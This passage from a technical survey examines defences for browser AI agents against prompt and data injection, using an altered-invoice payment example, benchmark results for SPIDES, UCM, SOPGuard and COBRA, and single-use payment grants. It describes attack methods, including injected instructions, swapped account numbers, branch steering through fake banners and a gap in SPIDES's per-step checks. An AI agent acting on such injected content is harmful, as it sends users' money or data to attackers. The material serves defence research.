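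Zverev and colleagues wanted to test the defence separately from the model, so once the malicious message reached the model, their software replaced the model's choices with the attacker's. The figure of 25 out of 25 therefore shows that SOPGuard's rule permits the disclosure, but it doesn't measure how often the disclosure would happen in practice.

Origin fails in these cases because it identifies only the website the data came from, not whether the data is private or who wrote it. The product name is public and the recovery address is private, but each carries only its website's label. A social network's pages contain the company's own text, the user's settings and messages from strangers, all under one label. The "forum poster" gets past origin checks on the web for the same reason.

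Another gap is that SOPGuard tracks the information an agent types but not why the agent types it. In the recovery email attack, the address does come from the social network, but the stranger decides that it should be published. In Hossen's experiment, the agents only had to click a button to approve a third party's access. SOPGuard runs its check when the agent uses tools for entering text, so such a click would probably not trigger it.

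Block's gate, by contrast, depends only on what might have prompted an action, not on the action's content. It would stop the agent at the settings page because the agent would already have read the stranger's message, but it would also stop the price check.

### Alice's invoice under each rule

The table applies each rule to these two cases and to Alice's payment. The SOPGuard results for the price check and the recovery email come from Zverev and colleagues' tests, and the rest follow from the designs. The Origin Sets results are for a case where Chrome has accepted every site the task needs, and they leave out Chrome's other safeguards.

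| Rule | Price check on two sites | Recovery email made public | Genuine invoice, £120 | Altered invoice, £920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's gate, with no exceptions | Stops or asks | Stops or asks | Stops or asks | Stops or asks |
| Agent Origin Sets | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Logged-out mode | Allows | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| SOPGuard | Asks | Allows | Asks | Asks |

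No rule treats the two invoices differently.

Under Block's gate, the agent opens the invoice and the harness stops it before it opens the bank's site. If Alice tells the agent to continue, it has to read the bank's form before filling it in. The form is also tool output, so the gate stops the agent again. An exception for using the bank after reading the plumber's site would remove the interruptions, but it would also let the attacker's payment through.

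Alice could also get around the gate without meaning to. Suppose she asks what the invoice says, and the agent replies that she owes £920 and gives the account number. She then tells it to go ahead. The harness has deleted the invoice page but kept the agent's reply, and no tool has run since Alice's last message. If the bank offers agents a tool that makes a transfer in one call, the gate allows the transfer. Alice might notice that the sum is wrong, but she is unlikely to know the plumber's account number.

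With Origin Sets, the plumber's site would be read-only and the bank read-writable. This would help if the altered invoice contained an instruction to search Alice's email for passwords, because her email has nothing to do with the task. It doesn't help with the payment, which uses only the two sites Alice's request requires. Chrome also checks a fixed list of sensitive sites and asks for confirmation before the agent goes to a bank, and the agent should try to pause again before paying. The request to confirm opening the bank's site would be the same whether or not the invoice had been altered.

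In logged-out mode, the agent can read the invoice but can't pay it. Alice can log in and make the transfer herself, but she may type in the attacker's account number if she relies on the agent's summary. If she specifically allows the agent to log in to the bank, it regains the access that the mode was meant to withhold.

SOPGuard comes closest to identifying the problem. It labels the account number with the plumber's origin and warns Alice when the agent tries to enter it on the bank's page. But the genuine account number also comes from the plumber's site, so the two origins shown in the pop-up that Wang and colleagues describe are the same whether or not the number is genuine.

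The amount could be a better clue. Alice told the agent to pay £120, so that figure needn't carry a website's label, whereas £920 appears only on the invoice. If the model attributed both figures correctly, SOPGuard would warn about the amount only when the invoice had been altered. That wouldn't help if the attacker changed only the account number. Alice never had that number, so the plumber's website is the proper place to find it, and the attacker's version has the same origin as the real one.

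## Can an agent use a page's content without letting the page choose the action?

Alice's agent needs only the account number from the plumber's invoice, and nothing else on the page should affect what the agent does. Several designs are meant to let the number through while keeping an attacker's instructions out, mostly by dividing the work between two models. An ordinary program between the models tracks what each has read.

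### Two models, one of which never reads the page

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the basic arrangement. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools such as email. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The program between them, called the controller, carries out the privileged model's steps. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, it works like this:

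1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
2. The privileged model, which has seen only that name, asks for a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

Even if the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox, the only model that reads it can't delete anything. The controller must never show the summary to the privileged model, because the summary might repeat the instruction. The controller can pass on a category after checking that it is on a fixed list.

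Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a gap in the pattern itself, and Willison explains it using their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. But an attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the assistant follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker. Alice's payment could go wrong in the same way.

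### CaMeL and FIDES

In DeepMind's CaMeL, a privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads anything untrusted. As the program runs, CaMeL tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes "Sources" tags, which record where a value came from, and "Readers" tags, which record who may see it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. Bob's address would be tagged as coming from the notes, so the policy could require the user's approval before the assistant sent anything there.

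CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its capabilities are tags on data, whereas Hardy's were references that granted the right to use something.

The general technique is information-flow control, which labels data by source and permitted readers, then allows or refuses actions according to the labels on the data that influenced them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system in which Microsoft researchers applied this technique. FIDES plans one step at a time, so it can adapt to the results of earlier steps. It hides a result from the planning model only if the result is less trusted or more private than what is already in the model's context.

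FIDES can also reveal a small part of a hidden result. If a user asks an agent to add any meeting requests in their email to a calendar, the planning model first needs only a yes-or-no answer on whether there is a request, which a quarantined model can provide. Costa and colleagues argue that a policy could let the agent act on such an answer, since one bit is unlikely to carry a prompt injection.

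The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks, no attack succeeded against any of the designs, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

The checks reduced task completion especially sharply in banking, where the basic agent's rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks with its checks on. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocks most banking actions once the planning model has read the file. Paying an invoice is a similar task.

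### From tools to web pages

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that both systems assume each tool has a known effect. A tool that sends email always sends email, but a click in a browser might open a menu or transfer money. A browser agent also has to see the page to know where to click, and the page may contain the attacker's text.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose planner never sees the screen. The planner writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie banner, and a quarantined model looks at the screen to determine which branch applies. The plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

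An attacker can't add a step to such a plan, but can affect which branch the agent takes, a technique Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and it led the agent to the attacker's site.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a less restrictive method, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM). The planning model receives the page with placeholders replacing reviews, comments and anything else the site's owner can't vouch for. The agent can query a quarantined model about a placeholder, but the answer must be a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a list. If a task needs free text, the user must approve it first.

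A value that must be a date can't carry an instruction to visit another website. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a false number can still pass as a number. This limit matters for Alice because the amount and the account number on her invoice are both numbers.

### Page labels and masked variables in SPIDES

SPIDES (Zverev et al., October 2026) applies the labels used in FIDES to web pages. Each piece of content has a label that marks it as Trusted or Untrusted and lists its permitted readers, which can include the user and any number of web origins. Content that everyone may read is Public.

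The operators of trusted sites add these labels to the code of their pages. The user keeps the list of trusted origins, and SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on those. In Zverev and colleagues' example, a shop labels a product's name and price as Trusted and a customer's review as Untrusted, and restricts a saved card number to the user and the shop. Unlabeled text takes the label of the element around it. If no surrounding element has a label, SPIDES treats the text as Trusted and Public.

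SPIDES ignores the labels on all other sites and treats everything there as Untrusted and Public, because an attacker could label their own page as trusted.

The agent harness also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything the main model has read so far. The context starts as Trusted and Public. When the agent opens a page, the harness gives the model a text outline of it, with some items replaced by variables such as [var_2]. Let *I*(*x*) be the integrity of an item *x* (Trusted or Untrusted) and *R*(*x*) its set of readers, and let *c* be the context. The harness hides *x* if

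*I*(*c*) = Trusted and *I*(*x*) = Untrusted, or *R*(*c*) is not a subset of *R*(*x*)

It hides anything that would make the context less trusted or more private. On the shop's page, the model sees the price but not the review or the card number.

The agent can still use a hidden item by putting its variable into a form without reading the content, or by passing the variable to a quarantined model, whose output becomes another variable. If the main model needs to see the content, it can have the harness reveal it, and the context then takes on the item's restrictions. Revealing one untrusted review makes the whole context Untrusted. Revealing the card number reduces the context's readers to *R*(*c*) ∩ *R*(*x*), which here are the user and the shop.

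The context label can only become stricter during a task. Block's gate, by contrast, clears its record whenever the user writes.

### The Trusted Action and Permitted Flow rules

SPIDES checks the agent's steps against two rules, where *v* is any variable used in a step and *o* is the origin that would receive the data.

**Trusted Action:** *I*(*c*) = Trusted, and *I*(*v*) = Trusted for every *v*

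**Permitted Flow:** *o* ∈ *R*(*c*), and *o* ∈ *R*(*v*) for every *v*

The first rule requires that nothing untrusted has influenced the step. The second requires that the receiving site is allowed to see everything the agent might be sending it. Which rule applies depends on the step and the site:

| Step | On a trusted origin | On any other origin |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page | Always allowed | Always allowed |
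| Fill in a field without submitting it | Either rule is enough | Either rule is enough |
| Click, open an address or submit a form | Trusted Action | Either rule is enough |
| Run the agent's own code | Blocked | Blocked |

If a step fails its check, SPIDES asks the user to approve it, except that it always blocks code.

Clicks face a stricter rule on trusted sites because the user has accounts there, so a click can spend money or delete something. On an unfamiliar site, SPIDES checks only what the agent might reveal, on the assumption that there is no account to misuse. Tracking where the user is logged in would be more precise, but Zverev and colleagues found this impractical because of single sign-on and cookies shared between subdomains.

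When satisfying either rule is enough, an agent that has read nothing untrusted may send private data to any site, on the assumption that the user's request called for it. Once the agent has read untrusted text, it may send data only to permitted readers.

These rules handle both cases that SOPGuard, the origin-based defence, got wrong. In the price check, SPIDES let the agent carry the product's name from one site to the other without approval in 21 of 25 runs. The other four runs required approval for other reasons, such as the agent revealing a hidden value.

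In the recovery email attack, the stranger's message made the context Untrusted. SPIDES still allowed the agent to type the address into the public profile, because the address and the profile were on the same site. It then blocked the click on "Save changes", which would have published the address.

### The test on 28 websites

Zverev and colleagues' test environment, MicroNet, has 28 linked websites with 470 pages. The user trusts 16 of the sites. It includes 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to make the agent take an unauthorized action, and half are meant to leak private data. The attacker's text appears on the attacker's own sites, in posts on honest sites and in embedded iframes.

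The researchers ran everything five times with each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They assumed that an attacker controls the output of any model that reads untrusted text. So in the 50 attacks that used instructions, their software replaced the main model's choices with the attacker's once the instruction had reached that model, as in the recovery email case.

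Each range below runs from the lowest to the highest average among the five models. Some of the totals are calculated from Zverev and colleagues' more detailed results.

| | No defence | SOPGuard | UCM | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 attacks that succeeded | 57.5–95.7% | 53.2–73.2% | 4.6–6.8% | 0% |
| 50 attacks using instructions | 58.0–97.6% | 54.8–77.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 attacks using false data | 40.0–80.0% | 30.0–50.0% | 43.3–63.3% | 0% |
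| Harmless tasks completed | 58.2–91.1% | 58.2–93.2% | 42.9–67.5% | 67.1–86.1% |
| Approvals per completed task | None | 0.22 | None | 1.84 |

SPIDES's perfect score against instructions follows from its design, because the harness applies the rules regardless of the model's output. The test does show that the software applied those rules correctly in these cases.

SPIDES reduced task completion by up to 11 percentage points compared with no defence. But it improved completion with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial. These models' safety filters had blocked some tasks that involved passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that material from the main model. Estimated model costs rose from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42.

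SPIDES requested approval about eight times as often as SOPGuard. With SPIDES, the agent revealed hidden values 1.10 to 2.73 times per task on average, and each untrusted value it revealed restricted what it could do next. SOPGuard made fewer requests partly because it doesn't check for attacks within one site. Zverev and colleagues then compared the defences after adding enough approval requests to give them all the same guarantees. When the user would approve at most eight requests per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM with every model.

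### False data instead of false instructions

UCM stopped every attack that used instructions but failed against about half of those that used false data. In these data injection attacks, the attacker changes information the agent needs for its task and doesn't have to tell the agent to do anything. The overall attack success rate against UCM is low mostly because only six of the benchmark's 56 attacks were data injections.

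Six attacks are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also ran these attacks differently, letting the models respond normally because they couldn't predict what the agent would ask the quarantined model. The rates therefore measure how often the false data misled these models, and a more skilful attacker might succeed more often.

A larger test found the same weakness in agents that plan in advance. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tried 74 attacks that used false information on a page to lead the agent to a harmful result. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against Foerster and colleagues' earlier agent, whose planner never sees the page. Hiding the page from the planner made almost no difference because the harmful step was already one of the plan's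 branches.

The false data may also look like something the system itself produced. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that imitate trusted details, such as an item's identifier or the record of where some text came from. These attacks could make several web agents, including Claude in Chrome, click on whatever the attacker chose.

Zingrillo and colleagues' own defence, COBRA, stopped all the attacks in their benchmark and retained 97% of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks. Before the agent opens a page, COBRA's planner sets which sites and operations each branch may use, and can restrict the values. A separate program then checks the agent's outgoing requests against those limits. COBRA doesn't verify that the information on a page is true, and its protection depends on how well the limits set in advance match what the user would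 accept.

### Alice's invoice

Alice's bank would be on her list of trusted sites, but the plumber's site probably wouldn't, because she has no account there. SPIDES would therefore treat the whole invoice as Untrusted and Public, and the main model would receive variables in place of the text.

This already removes part of the attack. The main model doesn't read the line about late fees, so that line can't cause it to pay £920. Alice gave the amount, £120, in her request, which SPIDES treats as Trusted, and the agent can type that amount into the bank's form. If she had only asked it to pay the invoice, the amount would have to come from the untrusted page too.

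The account number has to come from the invoice in any case. The quarantined model can find it, but the answer is still Untrusted, so a payment that depends on it breaks the Trusted Action rule. SPIDES can only ask Alice, and, as with SOPGuard, it would ask her the same question about a genuine invoice.

A harness that follows the published rules may never reach that question. Putting the hidden account number into the bank's form counts as filling in a field, and Permitted Flow allows it because the invoice is Public. The agent then clicks the button to send the money. The click contains no variable, and the context is still Trusted because the main model never read the invoice. If the harness checks each step separately, both steps pass and Alice's money goes to the attacker.

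Zverev and colleagues promise that any consequential action taken without human approval, including its arguments, will derive only from trusted data. To keep that promise here, the harness would have to record that the form contains an untrusted value, but their description of the rules doesn't include this step. None of the attacks in their test succeeded against SPIDES, so the results don't show a case where the promise was broken.

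If the agent reveals the invoice to the main model first, the context becomes Untrusted. SPIDES then requires Alice's approval before the agent opens the bank's site, and again before each click there.

COBRA would prompt the user earlier, during planning, for any critical value the task needs that neither the user nor an authorized source has provided. It would treat the answer as trusted for that request only. Alice would have to supply the account number before the agent started. She would probably copy it from the invoice, where the attacker has already changed it. A payee saved at the bank would be a safer source, but only if she had paid the plumber before.

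Chrome uses the two-model idea the other way round. The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, while a second model, the User Alignment Critic, sees only a description of each proposed action, not the pages' text. The critic can veto an action that doesn't serve the user's goal. Parker says that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design. The critic might notice a payment of £920 when Alice had asked for £120, but it couldn't recognize a wrong account number.

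### Correct labels and an ideal approver

SPIDES and UCM both need accurate labels, and few people other than a site's operator know which parts of a page contain text from strangers. Labelling may be manageable, since Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. But pages change, and SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as Trusted. An operator who adds a comment section and forgets to label it therefore exposes every agent that visits to any malicious instructions in the comments.

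Nikolić and colleagues tested one such mistake in UCM by leaving a single malicious element unmasked. 6% of attacks succeeded, compared with none when the labels were correct and 17% with no defence. They suggest that the rate stayed low because the agent's instructions included a warning about malicious content. If so, the remaining protection came from the model's caution, which these designs are supposed to make unnecessary.

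Software could label pages when site operators don't. Nikolić and colleagues gave a model the structure of a page with all the text removed, so that an attacker's words couldn't influence the model. The model missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. *Prismata* (2026) also derives labels without the site's help and tries to keep the attacker's text out of the decision.

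*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) instead records which script created or changed each element. This can identify an advertisement that another company's script inserted, but it wouldn't by itself identify a stranger's review that the shop's own script added.

Even a correct label shows only who is responsible for a text, not whether it is true. Suppose Alice tires of approving payments and adds the plumber's site to her trusted list. If an attacker then changes the account number on the invoice, SPIDES treats the new number as Trusted and the agent pays it without asking. A cross-site scripting flaw on a trusted site could have the same result. Zverev and colleagues assume that websites already defend effectively against such flaws and CSRF, so the bank would still need its anti-CSRF tokens.

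They also assume an ideal human. Their software approved every request in the harmless tasks and, in the attacks, rejected any request the attacker had influenced. For data injection, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the attacker's data had influenced the step.

Alice has no such help. She would see a request to pay an account and have to find out for herself whether the account belonged to the plumber. The 0% attack success rate means SPIDES either stopped each attack or referred it to someone who always gave the right answer. If that person had approved everything, the attacks that reached them would have succeeded.

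## What would a single-use permission for one action contain?

SPIDES and similar designs control what Alice's agent sends, but her bank still accepts any transfer submitted through its own form with her cookie. A per-action grant would give the bank something more specific to check. The grant is a capability that permits one stated action with stated arguments, once, before a deadline.

An anti-CSRF token is a good starting point because it is sent with a request and the bank can recognize the tokens it issued. But it doesn't specify what the request should do.

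### From token to grant

The code in an HMAC token covers only Alice's session identifier and a random value *n*. To make a grant, the bank uses the same secret key *k* on a longer message that describes the payment:

*m* = (*a*, H(*x*), *s*, *p*, *n*, *t*)

grant = *m*, HMAC(*k*, *m*)

Suppose that this time Alice phones the plumber for the account number, and approves a payment of £120 before her agent opens the invoice. The bank could issue a grant with these fields:

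| Field | Meaning | Alice's grant |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | The action | Transfer money |
| H(*x*) | A hash of the exact arguments | Hash of "from 00-33-44 11112222, to 00-11-22 12345678, amount 120.00, currency GBP, repeat never" |
| *s* | The receiving service | https://bank.example |
| *p* | The agent's public key | The key that belongs to Alice's harness |
| *n* | A nonce, meaning a value for one use only | A random 128-bit number |
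| *t* | The expiry time | 14:02:00, two minutes after issue |

A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same value. The grant doesn't have to include the payment details, because they arrive with the request and the bank can hash them again. Whoever approves the payment still needs to see the details, since nobody can read a payee from a hash. For an email, the arguments would be the recipients and the full text.

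The public key replaces the session identifier as the link between the grant and its holder. The harness keeps the matching private key and signs each request with it, so a thief who copies the grant can't use it. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines such a method for OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to a user's account on another service.

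An HMAC suits a bank that both issues and checks its grants, because anyone with the key to check a grant can also create one. If a separate service issues the grants, it should sign them with a private key, so the bank can check them but not create them.

A deadline limits how long an unused grant remains dangerous. OWASP's objection to expiry times in HMAC CSRF tokens is that those tokens aren't access tokens, so it doesn't apply to a grant, which is one.

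The hash has to cover every argument. If it left out the "repeat" field, an attacker could turn Alice's single payment into a monthly one without changing the payee or the amount. For the same reason, the bank should refuse requests with fields it doesn't recognize.

The issuer and the bank must also write the arguments in the same way, because "120" and "120.00" have different hashes. This is harder than it sounds, and Fett and colleagues sign only the method and address of a web request partly to avoid the "substantial difficulties" of putting whole messages into a standard form. The task is easier for a bank that defines its own short list of fields.

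### How the bank checks a grant

When a transfer request arrives with a grant, the bank would proceed as follows:

1. It recomputes the HMAC from the fields in the grant and rejects the request if the code is different.
2. It checks that *s* is its own address.
3. It checks the signature on the request against the public key *p*.
4. It checks that the request asks for action *a*, hashes the arguments it received and compares the result with H(*x*).
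5. It opens a database transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either all together or not at all. Within it, the bank refuses the request if it has already recorded *n* as used or if the time is past *t*. Otherwise it records *n* as used and makes the transfer.

The last step prevents a race between two copies of the same request. If the bank looked up the nonce first and recorded it later, both copies might pass the lookup before the bank recorded it, and Alice would pay twice. The database should also refuse to store the same nonce twice, so that one of the two copies fails and its transfer never takes effect.

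Recording the nonce and paying in separate steps would also cause errors if the bank crashed between them. The grant would be used up without a payment if the bank had recorded the nonce first, and the bank would accept the grant again if it had paid first.

The server has to keep a record of the nonces it has received, as with any single-use HMAC token, but the record can be short. A bank that received 100 grants a second, each valid for two minutes, would need to store about 12,000 nonces at a time to prevent replays.

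All the bank's servers must share that record. Fett and colleagues warn that a strict single-use check may not be feasible when several servers have no shared state. A bank can meet this requirement more easily than most services, because its servers already need a common record of how much money is in each account.

### What the grant stops

The table shows what would happen to five requests, each considered separately. In the first four, the harness has the grant for £120 that Alice approved after phoning the plumber.

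| Request | Result | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| £120 to the plumber at 14:00:40 | Paid | All checks pass |
| £920 to the attacker at 14:00:40 | Refused | The arguments have a different hash |
| The plumber's payment again at 14:01:10 | Refused | The nonce is already used |
| £120 to the plumber, first sent at 14:03:00 | Refused | The deadline has passed |
| £920 to the attacker, with a new grant for that payment | Paid | All checks pass |

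The second request is the altered-invoice attack. The agent reads the false account number after Alice has approved the real one, so the payment it attempts doesn't match the grant.

In the last case, Alice hasn't phoned the plumber. The agent reads the altered invoice first, then asks for a grant to pay £920 to the account shown there. If the issuer agrees, the grant contains the attacker's details, and the bank finds nothing wrong because the payment arrives on time, only once, and exactly as the grant describes.

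The grant protects a decision after someone has made it, so an attacker who influences the decision doesn't need to break the grant. The attacker could also ask for only £120 to make the request look more like what Alice wanted.

### Why the harness should hold the grant

A language model reads text from strangers and can repeat anything in its context. If that context included the grant or the private key, an attacker could inject an instruction to put either one in a web address, as Trail of Bits' attack did with a user's name.

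*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes keeping credentials in a wallet, a separate program that accepts only messages in a fixed format. The wallet signs on the agent's behalf, so private keys never enter a model's context. It also gives the same reply whenever it refuses a request, so an attacker can't learn its rules by comparing refusals. Subramanian and Sengupta accept that a wallet reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it, since a flaw in the software could still expose the keys.

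For Alice's payment, the model would only propose a transfer. The harness would find the matching grant, attach it, sign the request and send it to the bank. The model would then receive a result showing whether the payment succeeded.

Even without access to the key, a model can misuse it indirectly. Fett and colleagues describe a similar problem with hostile code inside a web application, which can't copy a key from secure storage but can get the application to sign new requests for as long as the application is online. A misled model could likewise get the harness to sign a payment to the attacker. With per-action grants, the harness has no grant to attach to that payment unless someone has approved it.

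The arrangement also fails if Alice's cookie is still enough to make a transfer, because the agent could open the bank's ordinary form and submit it with a valid anti-CSRF token. To prevent this, the bank would have to require a grant for every transfer, including those Alice makes by hand, or give the agent a separate login that can't move money without a grant. The second option is less disruptive for Alice, but it protects her only if the agent has no access to her session.

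### Retrying after a lost reply

If the bank makes the £120 transfer but the connection drops before its reply reaches the harness, the harness has no record of whether the plumber was paid.

If the harness sends the same grant again, a bank that follows the procedure strictly replies that the nonce has already been used. This prevents a second payment, but the model may treat the refusal as a failed payment and request a new grant. The new grant would have a new nonce, so the bank would accept it and pay the plumber again.

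A better design has the bank save the transfer's result with the nonce. When the same grant arrives again with the same arguments, the bank returns the saved result and does nothing else. The harness should request a new grant only after the bank confirms that it didn't make the first payment.

This is why the bank should look up the nonce before it checks the deadline. Otherwise, if the harness retried at 14:03, the bank would reply only that the grant had expired, without reporting what happened at 14:00. The bank would need to keep saved results for longer than two minutes, perhaps for several days.

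To retry an action, the harness would reuse the same grant but sign a new proof. Fett and colleagues recommend that a program create a new proof even when it repeats a harmless request, because a server may reject a proof it has seen before.

Some actions take place outside the bank's database. If the plumber has an account at another bank, the bank has to send the payment through a separate network, and it can't include that network's records in its own database transaction. It could first record the nonce and a pending payment together, then send the payment under a fixed reference number. After a crash, it would check whether the network had already received a payment with that reference before trying again.

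### Changes between approval and use

The destination account could change in the two minutes between approval and payment. Suppose the bank lets Alice choose from a list of saved payees, and the grant's arguments identify the payee as "payee 7" instead of by account number. If an attacker changed the account number saved for payee 7 after Alice approved the payment, the hash of the arguments would still match, and the money would go to the new account.

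Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes a token that guards against such changes. Chen treats an agent's actions like risks that an insurer might cover, and the system handles each one in three phases:

1. **Quote.** The system puts the proposed action into a standard form, reads the relevant data and estimates how much the action could cost if it went wrong.
2. **Bind.** It reserves that amount from a limited budget and issues a signed token.
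3. **Commit.** A separate program redeems the token and carries out the action, after checking that nothing important has changed.

The token contains at least eleven fields, including an expiry time, a hash of the action, the maximum amount reserved and a hash of the data the system read for the quote. At the commit phase, the program compares both hashes with the current action and data. If either differs, the token is no longer valid for the original action, and the system must prepare a new quote or fall back on a safer action, such as saving a large payment as a draft for a person to approve.

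Alice's grant could include the same protection. If *r* is the data that the approval relied on, the message becomes

*m* = (*a*, H(*x*), H(*r*), *s*, *p*, *n*, *t*)

The bank would reread *r* inside the transaction that makes the transfer, because the data could still change between an earlier check and the transfer.

The difficult part is deciding what belongs in *r*. For this payment, *r* should probably include the payee's record, because the attack above succeeds if the saved account number is left out. It should probably omit Alice's exact balance, because otherwise buying a coffee would invalidate the grant. The bank should instead check separately that the balance is at least £120.

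Equal data must also produce equal hashes. Chen gives detailed rules for this, such as sorting a table's rows and converting times to one time zone, so that a harmless difference in storage doesn't invalidate a token.

Chen's list of fields has no public key for the agent and no address for a receiving service. This makes sense for a system that controls both the issuing and use of tokens, but a token sent from Alice's harness to her bank would need a key and an address. Chen also excludes stolen credentials and takeovers of the program that carries out the actions, and says the system offers no defence if an attacker can create tokens directly.

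Chen's system would treat a refund that an agent splits into five smaller ones as one risk against one budget. A single grant can't do this. If Alice's bank issued ten separate grants for £92 each, every one would pass its own checks, so the bank would also need a limit on the total to catch the pattern.

### The European payment rule

European banks already have to issue something similar to a grant. The European Commission's technical standards on customer authentication (Delegated Regulation 2018/389) contain a rule known as dynamic linking, which applies to most online payments. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code for the payment must be specific to both. A change to either invalidates the code. Under the same regulation, a bank may accept each code only once.

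The payment code can be used only once and is tied to the amount and the payee, the two arguments that matter most in Alice's case. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the specified payees. Banks may skip this procedure for some small payments and for payees on a list the customer has approved.

The rule doesn't require the software that submits the payment to have its own key. It also doesn't ensure that the payee is the right one, so if Alice approves a payment to the attacker's account, the bank produces a valid code for that account.

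### Macaroons

Macaroons are a kind of cookie whose holder can restrict it without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson, Politz, Erlingsson and colleagues introduced them in *Macaroons* (2014). The service starts with an identifier and a code computed from its secret key *k*. Each new restriction *r* goes into another HMAC calculation, with the previous code as the key:

*c*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

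*c*ᵢ = HMAC(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Suppose the bank gives Alice's harness a macaroon for transfers in general. The harness could add restrictions for the plumber's account, £120 and a 14:02 deadline, then pass on the identifier, the restrictions and the final code *c*₃. The recipient can add another restriction but can't remove the deadline, because that would require *c*₂, which nobody can work out from *c*₃. The bank knows *k*, so it can repeat the calculation and check each restriction.

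Macaroons can therefore supply almost any field of a grant. They can also require proof from another service, such as one that asks Alice for approval. The bank must still keep a record to enforce single use. The harness keeps the general macaroon, so an attacker who takes over the harness can make any transfer.

Narrowing is most useful when one agent gives work to another. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a similar chain of signed tokens for planning a holiday. A user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and that agent gives a flight agent a token that lets it reserve seats for up to $1,500 but not pay for them. Once the user approves the whole plan, the coordinating agent revokes the first tokens and issues new ones for more precise sums. The new tokens are close to per-action grants.

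A service that checks a token entirely on its own can't detect that someone has revoked it before it expires. Subramanian and Sengupta prefer an online check despite the delay it adds, but the check is less necessary for a grant that lasts two minutes.

### OAuth scopes, payment details and keys

OAuth traditionally limits an access token with scopes, which are short labels such as "payments" or "read email". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) explains that a scope can express read access to a profile but not a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. It adds a structured description that can include the action, the service's address, the amount, the payee's name and the account number.

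"OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests" (RFC 9396) uses a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A" as its main example. The issued token also names the service that should accept it and includes an expiry time and a transaction number. It is still broader than a permission for a single action, because its holder can start, check and cancel the payment, and one version lasts for an hour. The transaction number is for tracing the payment, and nothing in the standard makes the token single-use.

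The standard also has no general method for deciding whether one description permits more than another. "Write" might include permission to read in one service but not in another. A bank can define the rules for its own payments, but an agent that works with many services can't assume they all use the same rules.

DPoP supplies the agent's key. For each request, the client signs a short proof containing a unique identifier, the time, the request's method and address, and a hash of the access token. The proof doesn't cover the request's body, so if the bank accepts transfers at one address, the harness's proof is equally valid for sending £120 to the plumber or £920 to the attacker.

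Fett and colleagues allow extensions that sign more of the request, so a bank could add H(*x*) to the proof. DPoP also has a field called a nonce, which differs from the single-use value in a grant because the server can accept the same DPoP nonce many times. The server uses the proof's unique identifier to detect replays.

### Current drafts

A draft standard from June 2026 brings most of these fields together. Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a way for a service to demand approval for one particular operation. Alice's payment would work like this:

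1. The agent asks the bank to pay £120 to the plumber.
2. The bank refuses for now and returns a challenge, which is a signed description of the payment.
3. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to a client program that Alice trusts.
4. The client sends it to an authorization server, which checks the bank's signature and gets any approval the payment needs.
5. The server issues an access token for the payment described in the challenge.
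6. The agent repeats its request with the token, and the bank compares the request with the token and the challenge.

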